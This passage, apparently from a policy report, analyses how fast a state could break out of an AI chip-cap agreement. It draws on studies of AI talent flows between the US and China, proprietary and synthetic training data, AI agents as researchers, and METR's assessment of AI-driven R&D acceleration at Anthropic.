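The table shows the yearly improvement in methods raised to the power of the lag in years, as in the breakout model. It does this for the current lag, Epoch AI's older average and CAISI's estimate. The calculation assumes that the whole lag comes from differences in methods.

| Lag | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 16-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
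|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 11 |
| 8 months | 2.1 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 15 |

The 16-fold and 60-fold columns overstate the leader's advantage because they use catch-up rates, which include the help a latecomer gets from existing models and recipes. The leader had no such help, so its own methods improved more slowly during the months of its lead. The 3-fold and 6-fold columns give a better estimate of the multiplier for the current lag, about 1.3 to 1.6.

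At 6-fold progress, the leader's threefold advantage in the breakout example corresponds to the longer lags that CAISI measured. If the advantage were 1.6-fold and everything else stayed the same, the leader would still need 5.3 months, but the follower would need 7.1 instead of 10.2. The follower's rivals, who need six months to detect a violation and respond, would have about a month to spare.

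The lag could be longer in a breakout. The follower was three months behind when the leader's products were on sale. In a race to a forbidden capability, it would not be able to query the leader's model or learn from an announcement which approach had worked.

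## Workforce studies of where leading AI researchers train and work

In a breakout, a state would have to build the forbidden model with the researchers it had or could quickly recruit. Nobody keeps a list of the people who can do this work, so most studies of AI talent sample researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a large and prestigious annual AI conference, and look up where they studied and where they work.

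### Conference authors from 2019 to 2026

MacroPolo (2020), a think tank that has since closed, began the series with a tracker that sampled 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. It used the country of each author's first degree as a rough proxy for origin. MacroPolo repeated the study for 2022, and The Economist applied the same method to 600 random papers from December 2025, with almost 4,000 authors.

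| NeurIPS | Authors with a first degree from China | Authors working in China | Authors working in the US | Chinese graduates who stayed in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 11% | 59% | about a third |
| 2022 | nearly half | 28% | 42% | 58% |
| 2025 | half | 37% | 32% | 68% |

Two changes of similar size explain China's rise. Its universities produced 1.7 times as large a share of the authors in 2025 as in 2019, and those graduates were about twice as likely to work in China. The Economist calculates that top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028 if the trend continues. But China's share of the workforce grew by 17 percentage points from 2019 to 2022 and by only nine from 2022 to 2025.

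A newer count, reported in The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), covers papers instead of people. Mainland China and Hong Kong together accounted for more than half of the papers at a leading AI conference, and the United States for about 32 percent.

Broader counts differ on which country has more researchers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the United States first. Digital Science, a data firm cited by The Economist, finds more active AI researchers in China than in America, Britain and Europe combined. The results may differ partly because the two counts include different people. Stanford includes developers, and 47 percent of the Chinese researchers in Digital Science's count are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West.

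### Who stays and who goes home

The United States has kept most of the Chinese researchers it already had. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere, a loss of about 2 percent a year. In a group of 100, chance alone could shift the result by six or seven points either way, but CSET's *Voices of Innovation* reported the same 87 percent in September 2022 for all leading AI researchers in the country who were born or educated abroad.

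The Economist found that more people return. Of the Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12 percent were back in China in 2019 and 28 percent in 2025. These samples include people who went home straight after their degrees, whereas everyone Sheehan and Zhuang followed was still in the United States in 2019.

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has also fallen, by 89 percent since 2017 and by 80 percent in the last year. These figures imply that the inflow was still at 55 percent of its 2017 level a year earlier, so about half of the fall came in a single year. That is too short a time to show whether the inflow will stay so low. More researchers still enter the country than leave it, according to Fortune (2026).

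A single departure can matter far more than one would expect from these percentages. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In 2023 he founded Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model.

### The people behind DeepSeek

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, updated its study of the people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers, the latest being the V4 paper of April 2026. The papers list 356 authors. Of the 271 whose careers the researchers could trace, 145 have spent their entire careers at Chinese institutions. This shows that China can staff a strong laboratory largely with people who have stayed in the country.

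The study also found that 70 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and concluded that America struggles to retain researchers. The sample can't support that conclusion, because people who write papers for a Chinese company are likely to live in China, and a Chinese graduate who stayed at Google would not appear among the authors. Sheehan and Zhuang started from people working in America, so their figure is a much better guide to retention.

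American experience may still matter near the top of DeepSeek. Thirty-one people are listed as authors on all seven papers, and only ten of them have had wholly Chinese careers. The 80 authors with any American affiliation are also the most cited. The Economist, by contrast, reports that no core contributor to DeepSeek-R1 held a foreign degree. Both findings can be true, because an affiliation may come from a short visit. In the first version of *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart found that 63 percent of the contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

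### How many people can advance the frontier

Far fewer people can advance the best AI models than can write a good AI paper. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people can advance these models. The figure falls to thousands if only the technical staff of frontier companies are counted, and rises to tens of millions if every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company is included.

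NeurIPS 2025 alone accepted more than 5,000 papers. With six or seven authors each, they have about 35,000 author listings, though some people are listed more than once. That is about the size of Scher's whole frontier workforce, but it includes many students and specialists who have never worked on a large training run. The teams behind individual models are much smaller. The Economist examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, some of whom worked in marketing or design, and seven DeepSeek papers had 356 authors in total.

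Conference samples may also exaggerate China's position. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences for promotion and that Chinese companies with open models may encourage staff to publish, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. The samples could also be misleading about how much American laboratories depend on Chinese talent. About 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, but only 15 percent of the GPT-5 contributors had any Chinese degree. On a leaked list of staff at Meta's new superintelligence laboratory, half were from China.

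The most serious omission in these workforce studies is the people who keep a frontier training run going. They coordinate tens of thousands of chips, recognise from a slight change in the loss that something is wrong, and decide whether to continue or restart. People learn much of this skill through practice and cannot fully write it down. It is concentrated in the few companies that have trained frontier models, and a state whose experts had never done so would have to learn during its breakout, on chips it could not spare. A state with one experienced team and few other researchers might well finish sooner than a state with many researchers but no such team. National totals of researchers matter more over several years, when a country has to replace staff and try many ideas.

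Between April 2025 and June 2026, the number of DeepSeek authors in the Hoover study rose from 223 to 356, while the number who had signed every paper remained at 31. This suggests that experience at DeepSeek may be concentrated in a stable core, but signing every paper does not show how much each person contributed.

### What a better team does to breakout time

Researchers affect breakout time in two ways. A larger or more talented team raises g, the rate at which methods improve, and an experienced team wastes less of the state's physical compute, K, on failed runs.

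In the economic model of research discussed earlier, with estimates for OpenAI, researchers have about two thirds of the weight among the inputs. If research has no other diminishing returns, a state that doubles its staff while compute stays fixed raises g by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. This estimate is probably too high, because people duplicate each other's work and compete for the same chips. DeepSeek's growth is another, weaker reason for caution. Its pool of authors grew by 60 percent, yet American government testers still placed its V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier. But the pool also counts people who contributed only to older papers, and DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals.

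The table applies these assumptions to the breakout example with 6-fold yearly progress. Each row changes one thing.

| | Follower (months) | Leader (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10.2 | 5.3 |
| Twice the research staff | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Half the research staff | 12.6 | 6.0 |
| One twentieth of the research staff | 19.6 | 7.4 |
| 30 percent of compute lost to failed runs | 12.1 | 6.7 |

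The leader would lose more time by wasting 30 percent of its compute than by losing half its researchers. It starts with good methods and finishes before further research can add much, so the competence of the people running the chips matters more than the number of researchers. Wasting 18 percent would be enough to delay the leader to the six-month line at which its rivals could stop it. The 30 percent figure is an assumption, and the actual delay depends on when a run fails, since a fault that ruins a run in its last week could set the leader back months.

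The row with a twentieth of the staff represents a secret project under a ban on research. Scher informally guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. In either country, a project of that size would be slow enough for rivals to stop. But a government could recall its former researchers once it decided to break out, and nobody knows how much of their skill would survive several years of other work. AI systems that can do research would further ease the shortage of researchers.

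### Travel bans and visa fees

China treats its AI researchers as a strategic asset and restricts their movement. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Investment rules that took effect on 1 July restrict companies' ability to send technical staff across the border, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Since 15 September, the government has also been able to bar citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules and endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

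Later that month the authorities extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that this is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether the rule covers the families of all restricted staff. Such controls keep know-how in the country, but they may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning, since they might not be able to leave again. *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (InternetUA, 2026) cites a similar warning from Bloomberg that specialists with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or emigrate.

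The United States has instead made it more expensive to hire foreigners. In September 2025 the Trump administration began charging $100,000 for new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. A federal court in Washington upheld the fee that December, but one in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026, according to the physics organisation AIP. In August the government proposed a fee of $103,265, which companies would pay even for foreign graduates of American universities. Universities and non-profit research organisations would be exempt (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee*). A month later the administration renewed the original fee and added further restrictions (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*).

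The richest laboratories can afford the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. Bodley (2026), in *Trump's $100K H‑1B Fee Was Meant to Slow Foreign Tech Hiring*, found that some of America's 30 most valuable startups were hiring more H-1B workers than before the fee. A breakout would probably rely on one of these rich laboratories, so the fee does little to lengthen American breakout time today. It could matter more in ten years if it drives away students and smaller companies. Uncertainty over visas is already deterring applicants, according to The Economist. In 2025, Purdue University in Indiana withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' links to China.

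Researchers were already moving abroad less before these measures. According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, 42 percent of top-tier researchers worked outside their home country in 2022, down 13 percentage points from 2019. When fewer researchers change countries, methods spread more slowly and either side's lead lasts longer.

### If foreign staff left

The United States has far more to lose from a sudden departure of researchers. Suppose the 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions whose first degree is from China stopped working there, and that all researchers are equally productive. American methods would then improve 3.8-fold a year instead of 6-fold. An immediate American breakout would take 5.7 months instead of 5.3, because the United States would keep its chips and existing methods. If the same people all joined Chinese institutions, China's research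 workforce would grow by about 30 percent and its methods would improve 8.5-fold a year. China would erase a threefold American head start in about 17 months, or much sooner if the newcomers brought American methods with them.

Nothing in the record suggests a movement on that scale. Only ten of the 100 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed went to China in six years, despite the pandemic, visa trouble and suspicion of espionage. A crisis between the United States and China might change that, and the US government could also lose researchers by dismissing those it no longer trusted. US security clearances normally require citizenship, so a secret government project might exclude some of the people who developed the methods it needed.

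China would lose little if Washington recalled American citizens, because China's leading laboratories are staffed mostly by Chinese graduates. Beijing can stop people from leaving, but it has much less power over those who have built careers in California. A first degree from Beijing does not prove Chinese citizenship, and citizenship does not determine whom a person would work for in a breakout. Some researchers would follow their government, some would follow their employer or family, and others would refuse to join a project that broke an international agreement.

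## Studies of proprietary and state-held data as a training advantage

A state that broke out of a chip cap would train on all the data it had, including some that its rival could not get. Both countries can download the public web, but neither can download the other's AI service logs, its government archives or everything its strongest models have written. How much this exclusive data shortens a breakout depends largely on whether it improves a model's general capability or only its performance on narrow tasks.

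### How data raises effective compute

Useless text takes as much compute to train on as good text, so a developer who can discard the useless half of a collection halves the compute needed for training. Developers typically remove duplicates and garbled pages, then use a small classifier to score the remaining documents. This takes little compute. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filters pretraining text for safety reasons, the whole process added less than 1 percent to training compute. Finding a good filter takes more compute, because developers have to train many models to compare the candidates.

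Other kinds of data are more useful after pretraining. Expert-written examples show a model what a good answer looks like. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human demonstrations and ratings to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Logs of real use record which answers people accept, correct or abandon.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable answers. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek trained its experimental model R1-Zero this way using about a fifth of the compute it had used for pretraining. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from below 20 percent to 71 percent. Models can also write examples and tasks themselves, which developers call synthetic data.

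### What filtering experiments show

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, gives one of the most careful estimates of a data multiplier. The team ranked web documents by their similarity to sample benchmark questions and kept the top tenth. They then trained more than 500 models with between 6 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP and fitted a scaling curve to each dataset. For the same performance, models trained on the selected text needed 4.7 times less compute than models trained on the full collections, and 1.8 to 2.8 times less than models trained on text from strong public filters.

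Much of that gain came from choosing text that resembled the tests. The team measured the multipliers on the same ten benchmarks it had used to select the text. When the team selected text using 39 other benchmarks, the largest models' advantage over those trained with a leading public filter shrank from 1.7 points to 0.2 on one web collection, and from 1.6 to 0.7 on another. The multiplier over unselected text also varied by task, from 10.4 on easy science questions to 1.8 on a test of what pronouns refer to. A state could therefore gain a lot on tasks it had chosen in advance but much less in general capability.

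*FLUX* (2026) reports a smaller gain from a newer filtering pipeline. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the pipeline's data needed 34 percent less compute to reach the same score as one trained on a leading public dataset, a compute multiplier of 1.5.

All of these experiments were much smaller than frontier training runs. The largest models in the Apple study took 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than a thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP run. The study also found that larger models need looser filters. The best share of text to keep was 3 percent at 10^20 FLOP and 30 percent at 10^23. If that trend continued, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP it would be best to keep all the text in these collections, which had already gone through basic cleaning.

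Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether even the basic cleaning is necessary. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, often repeating the text many times. With the smallest model, most filters continued to produce better results than the raw text. With 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually produced better results than all five filters, including one that kept only 2 percent of it. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words the team had shuffled.

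When compute is plentiful and text is scarce, filtering discards text that the model could still have used. Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the full raw archive of 240 trillion fragments might overtake training on a standard cleaned version at about 10^30 FLOP, ten thousand times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. Basic cleaning will therefore remain worthwhile for a long time, although finer selection may stop helping far sooner.

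If so, a lead in filtering shrinks as training runs get larger, unlike the advantage from a scale-dependent innovation, which grows. A leader whose threefold advantage came from better filters would show it in small lawful runs but lose part of it in a large breakout run.

A lack of data on a subject has the opposite effect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed material on a chosen subject and found that models then improved more slowly on that subject as compute grew, so the handicap was larger in larger runs. If only one state holds good data on a subject, its rival may be unable to close the gap with a larger run.

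### User data

AI companies see what people ask for and what they do with the answers. Cursor, a maker of coding software, reported in September 2025 that it had trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The improvement is narrow because the model mainly learned when a suggestion was worth making.

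Logs of AI agents that work for hours could be more broadly useful, because they show where models get stuck on real projects. But no leading laboratory has published a compute multiplier for its user data, so the size of this advantage is unknown. Contracts with business customers also often forbid laboratories from training on the customers' data, which makes much of the most valuable professional work unavailable for training.

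Collecting user data takes chips, because a company has to run its models for customers. A government that moved those chips to a breakout would keep the old logs but collect far fewer new ones.

### State data and the facial-recognition study

Governments hold health records, satellite images, surveillance video, scientific measurements and military archives that companies often cannot get elsewhere. One of the best-known successes is the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures that started at an American national laboratory. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* notes that it provided the training data for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting those structures. AlphaFold was a major advance in biology, but it does not have broad abilities.

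The best causal evidence on state data comes from facial recognition in China. A company that builds a system for a police force can train its algorithms on video from the force's cameras. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the companies' names. They called a police contract data-rich if the local area had more surveillance cameras per resident than the median, and data-scarce otherwise.

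The study uses a triple-differences design to measure how a company's software output changed after its first police contract, and how much more it changed if the contract was data-rich. Comparing police contracts only with each other removes the effect of benefits they all bring, such as income and official contacts. Three years after the contract, companies with data-rich contracts had released 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20 percent over their earlier output. The 95 percent interval is about 0.8 to 2.9 products. Their output of government software also rose, by 2.9 products.

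Companies with data-rich contracts were older and better funded on average, but their output had not been diverging from that of the other companies before the contracts. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues controlled for contract value and local income, and when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai. This is good evidence that the data itself helped.

The result may not apply to language models. Street video is exactly the data needed to train facial-recognition algorithms, and private companies had no close substitute. Language models learn mostly from text on every subject, much of which is public, and more video of faces would do little to improve their programming or chemistry. The study also counts products rather than measuring capabilities, and it compares Chinese companies only with one another, so it can't show how far state data put China ahead of other countries. Beraja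 and colleagues suggest that the effect could extend to health and geospatial data, but these would also mostly help specialised systems.

State data could still matter a great deal if the forbidden capability is narrow. Records of nuclear tests would hardly improve a model's general reasoning, but they might help it design a weapon. In the breakout model, the state with those records would need less effective compute, E, than its rival, even if both had the same chips and training methods.

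### National data programmes

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called scientific datasets prepared for AI a "national strategic asset" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*). The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched that November, is meant to combine such datasets with computing and AI models under the Department of Energy. The White House order gave the energy secretary 120 days to identify the first datasets and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and approved companies. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Data Team* also includes in the plan experimental and simulation data from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal.

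Preparing the data has been slow. In slides from March 2026, when the 120 days ended, the Department of Energy (2026) assigned "Data Detectives" to find out what data existed and where. In May, Grisham (2026), who co-leads the mission's data team, said the system was still being built and that each laboratory would keep control of its own data. The remaining obstacles included agreements on data use, security standards and large stores of old data that needed modernising. Fermilab (2026), a particle physics laboratory, explained that raw instrument readings often lack the structure and descriptions needed to train models.

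The mission has delivered more on computing and access. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* reports that the first funding round gave 342 organisations access to a shared platform for models, datasets and computing. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), which marked the mission's first year in November 2026, lists 297 research projects, a new supercomputer, and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners. These headline figures do not include a count of datasets ready for training.

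In *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, Wilkinson (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the partners. Their contributions give government scientists access to frontier AI. Letting the companies train their general models on government data is a separate matter, and would depend on the data agreements that Grisham listed as unfinished.

China has tried to create a national market for data. A December 2022 policy separated the rights to hold, process and sell data, so that agencies and companies could share it without giving it up. The government opened a National Data Administration in October 2023, and since January 2024 companies have been able to record data as an asset in their accounts. In August 2025 the administration said China had built more than 35,000 high-quality datasets, totaling over 400 petabytes.

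That total is weak evidence about language models. The text of the 240-trillion-fragment web archive takes up only about one petabyte, so most of the Chinese data is presumably images, video and instrument readings. The total also doesn't show how much of the data AI developers have used, or whether using it improved their models.

### Synthetic data as stored compute

Synthetic data can let later models benefit from compute used earlier. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem a hundred times and a checker accepts one solution. A later model can train on that solution without repeating the other 99 attempts.

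Large amounts of compute can be stored this way. Generating a fragment of text takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for it. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per fragment performs 2 × 10^24 operations to write ten trillion fragments. The best trillion of these would take up about four terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The hidden cluster of 16 H100s described earlier would need about four years to perform as many operations.

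Rules on training compute differ on whether they count the compute used to generate synthetic data. The EU's AI Act counts it, but President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not. According to Epoch AI, generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 percent as much compute as pretraining the model, though phi-4 is an extreme case.

An equal chip cap limits how much data each state can generate after the agreement begins, but it does not affect the data either state had already stored. A limit on the size of training runs covers neither kind of data unless it includes a rule like the EU's.

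Permitted work would add to the stock of data, because a company could save the answers its models give customers. Grisham's slides propose that the Genesis platform could store every "thought" and response it generates, partly to refine models. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* notes that the platform will include synthetic data generated on the Energy Department's computers. These are ordinary scientific uses, but under a chip cap they would also build a reserve of data for a later training run.

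The table shows what such a reserve could do in the breakout example with 6-fold yearly progress.

| Share of the required effective compute that stored data replaces | Follower (months) | Leader (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 5.3 |
| A quarter | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Half | 6.9 | 3.1 |

These shares are assumptions, because nobody has published how much compute stored data saves for a frontier model. The phi-4 figure covers only what it took to make its data. The leader would probably have the better stock, because its models generate better data. If stored data replaced half of the leader's requirement and a quarter of the follower's, the leader would finish 5.6 months before the follower, compared with 4.9 months if neither had stored data.

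### How long the stock keeps its value

Text written by a model loses value as better models appear. Ho and colleagues find that frontier capability rises each year by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so year-old answers come from a much weaker model. They also become cheaper to replace. If the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls 3.2-fold a year, as the price data discussed earlier suggest, the cost of recreating the text halves about every seven months and falls to a tenth after two years. As long as research continues, most model-written text would probably be worth little after two or three years.

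A research freeze would change this, because nobody could develop better models or more efficient ways to run them. A stock of data generated just before the agreement would keep most of its value while the freeze lasted. It would be especially valuable to a hidden project with too few chips to generate its own.

Some data stays useful longer even without a freeze. Checkable tasks remain useful until models solve them almost every time, and developers can store collections of them. Epoch AI notes that Moonshot, in developing Kimi K2, used models to generate complete practice environments with tools, tasks and grading rules. Scientific measurements can stay useful for decades. The Protein Data Bank, which AlphaFold was trained on, opened in 1971, almost half a century before AlphaFold's breakthrough.

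## AI systems as researchers under a compute cap

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task on its own. Given a goal such as reducing the compute a training run needs, it reads the existing code, writes a change, launches a test and studies the result before trying again. A state short of researchers can run thousands of these agents without recruiting anyone. Under a chip cap, however, running them leaves fewer chips for experiments and for training the next model.

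### How many researchers fit on a chip

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of text, so generating one token takes 2 × 10^11 operations. An H100 running at a tenth of its theoretical speed would then generate about 500 tokens a second, enough for ten agents at 50 each. If a state with 100,000 H100 equivalents set aside a fifth of them, it could run 200,000 agents day and night. Scher estimated the whole human frontier workforce at tens of thousands.

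The comparison overstates the agents' contribution, since many would duplicate each other's work. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt notes that "four times the labour" could mean having four times as many similar employees or having existing employees do everything four times as fast. He considers the speedup far more useful. Running more copies of an agent is closer to adding employees, while making an agent faster or more capable is closer to speeding up existing ones.

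### Four times the labour on equal chips

Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, relates the pace of research to its two main inputs:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Software progress is the pace at which methods improve, written as g in the breakout model. Research compute is the compute used for experiments, and "labour" means the faster kind of labour. Both inputs are measured relative to their starting levels. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace.

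If two states have equal research compute but one has four times the labour, that state's methods improve 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. In the breakout example, 6-fold yearly progress would become 47-fold. A leader with this advantage would break out in 4.0 months instead of 5.3, while the follower would still need 10.2 months. If both states had four times the labour, the follower would need 6.8 months.

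The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement, and he finds quite different ones plausible. Quadrupling the labour gives only 1.5 times the progress if the exponent for labour is 0.3, but 2.6 times if it is 0.7.

Greenblatt also attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. A cap that stopped training runs from growing would therefore slow progress by a third at first. By his formula, 2.1 times as much labour would make up for the loss, although the benefit of the extra labour would fade as new ideas became harder to find.

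So far the extra labour has been free. The next table charges for it, by taking the agents' chips away from experiments.

| Share of research chips that run AI workers | Progress with four times the labour |
|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 2.1 |
| 20 percent | 1.9 |
| 50 percent | 1.6 |
| 82 percent | 1.0 |

At 82 percent the state gains nothing. Suppose, as in the 20 percent row, that a fifth of the chips adds three times the labour of the human staff. If more chips brought proportionally more labour, the best share of chips to give the AI researchers would be about half, and progress would be 2.4 times the original pace. Duplicated work would lower both figures.

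A state that is breaking out needs chips to train the forbidden model as well as to do research. In the breakout example, every chip trained the model and methods improved anyway. Suppose instead that half the chips train the model, half do research, and methods improve 2.1 times as fast. The leader then takes 5.7 months, slightly longer than before, but the follower takes 8.7 months instead of 10.2, because faster improvement has more time to help in a longer project.

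### Whether labour can replace experiments

Greenblatt's formula has no ceiling. With enough labour, research can go as fast as anyone likes on a fixed number of experiments. Many economists doubt this, because an idea is worth little until somebody tests it. A more general formula lets the answer vary:

software progress = (0.55 L^ρ + 0.45 E^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where L is labour, E is research compute and ρ determines how easily one replaces the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). At an elasticity of 1 the formula becomes Greenblatt's. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes. Below 1 they are complements, and however much labour a state adds, its fixed experiments eventually hold it back.

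| Elasticity of substitution | 4 times the labour | 10 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 24 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.5 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | No ceiling |

At four times the labour the rows hardly differ, so early data on AI assistance are not enough to tell which is right. Tom Davidson, who thinks laboratories can learn a lot from small experiments, argues that compute becomes a bottleneck only after AI labour has already sped up research considerably. Only the second row fits that view, because its ceiling is far away, while a state in the first row gets most of the possible gain from its first fourfold increase in labour.

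The main attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour are substitutes in their baseline model but complements in a second model that accounts for the growing size of state-of-the-art models. The results differ because a laboratory's compute can grow enormously without increasing the number of frontier-sized experiments it can run.

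Which version applies depends partly on the agreement's terms. If research needs tests at the scale of the largest models, and a ceiling on run size stops those models from growing, a fixed stock of chips can keep running the same number of full-sized tests. Without a ceiling, the same chips can run fewer such tests with each generation of larger models. The sample is also small, covering four companies over ten years, and almost all of it predates agents that can do research.

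Besides experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers human labour, compute for running the agents and compute for training as possible bottlenecks. If agents can do some parts of research but not others, the remaining human work delays the rest, and each additional chip used to run agents contributes less. An equal chip cap would tighten all of these constraints except human labour, which may differ between the two states.

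### METR's inspection of Anthropic

The best evidence on AI labour inside a laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

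METR's access to Anthropic's information was unusually deep but limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most Anthropic employees could start using them. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

METR measured capability with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper.

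When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

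METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

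Individual tasks have sped up much more than the company as a whole. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. In an earlier review of an Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and framing and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer, which the company says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware describes an internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A laboratory can speed up one well-defined task 52-fold while only doubling its overall pace, because it also has to choose its ideas and wait for its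 training runs.

Anthropic had put the acceleration slightly lower, stating in its public risk report in August that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

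Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made the work harder to check. Anthropic had already named compute and training information as commercially sensitive in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks before the assessment.

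*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, which weakens the finding. The finding also may not hold for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, because METR was studying a company that could still add more.

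### How much of the acceleration came from chips

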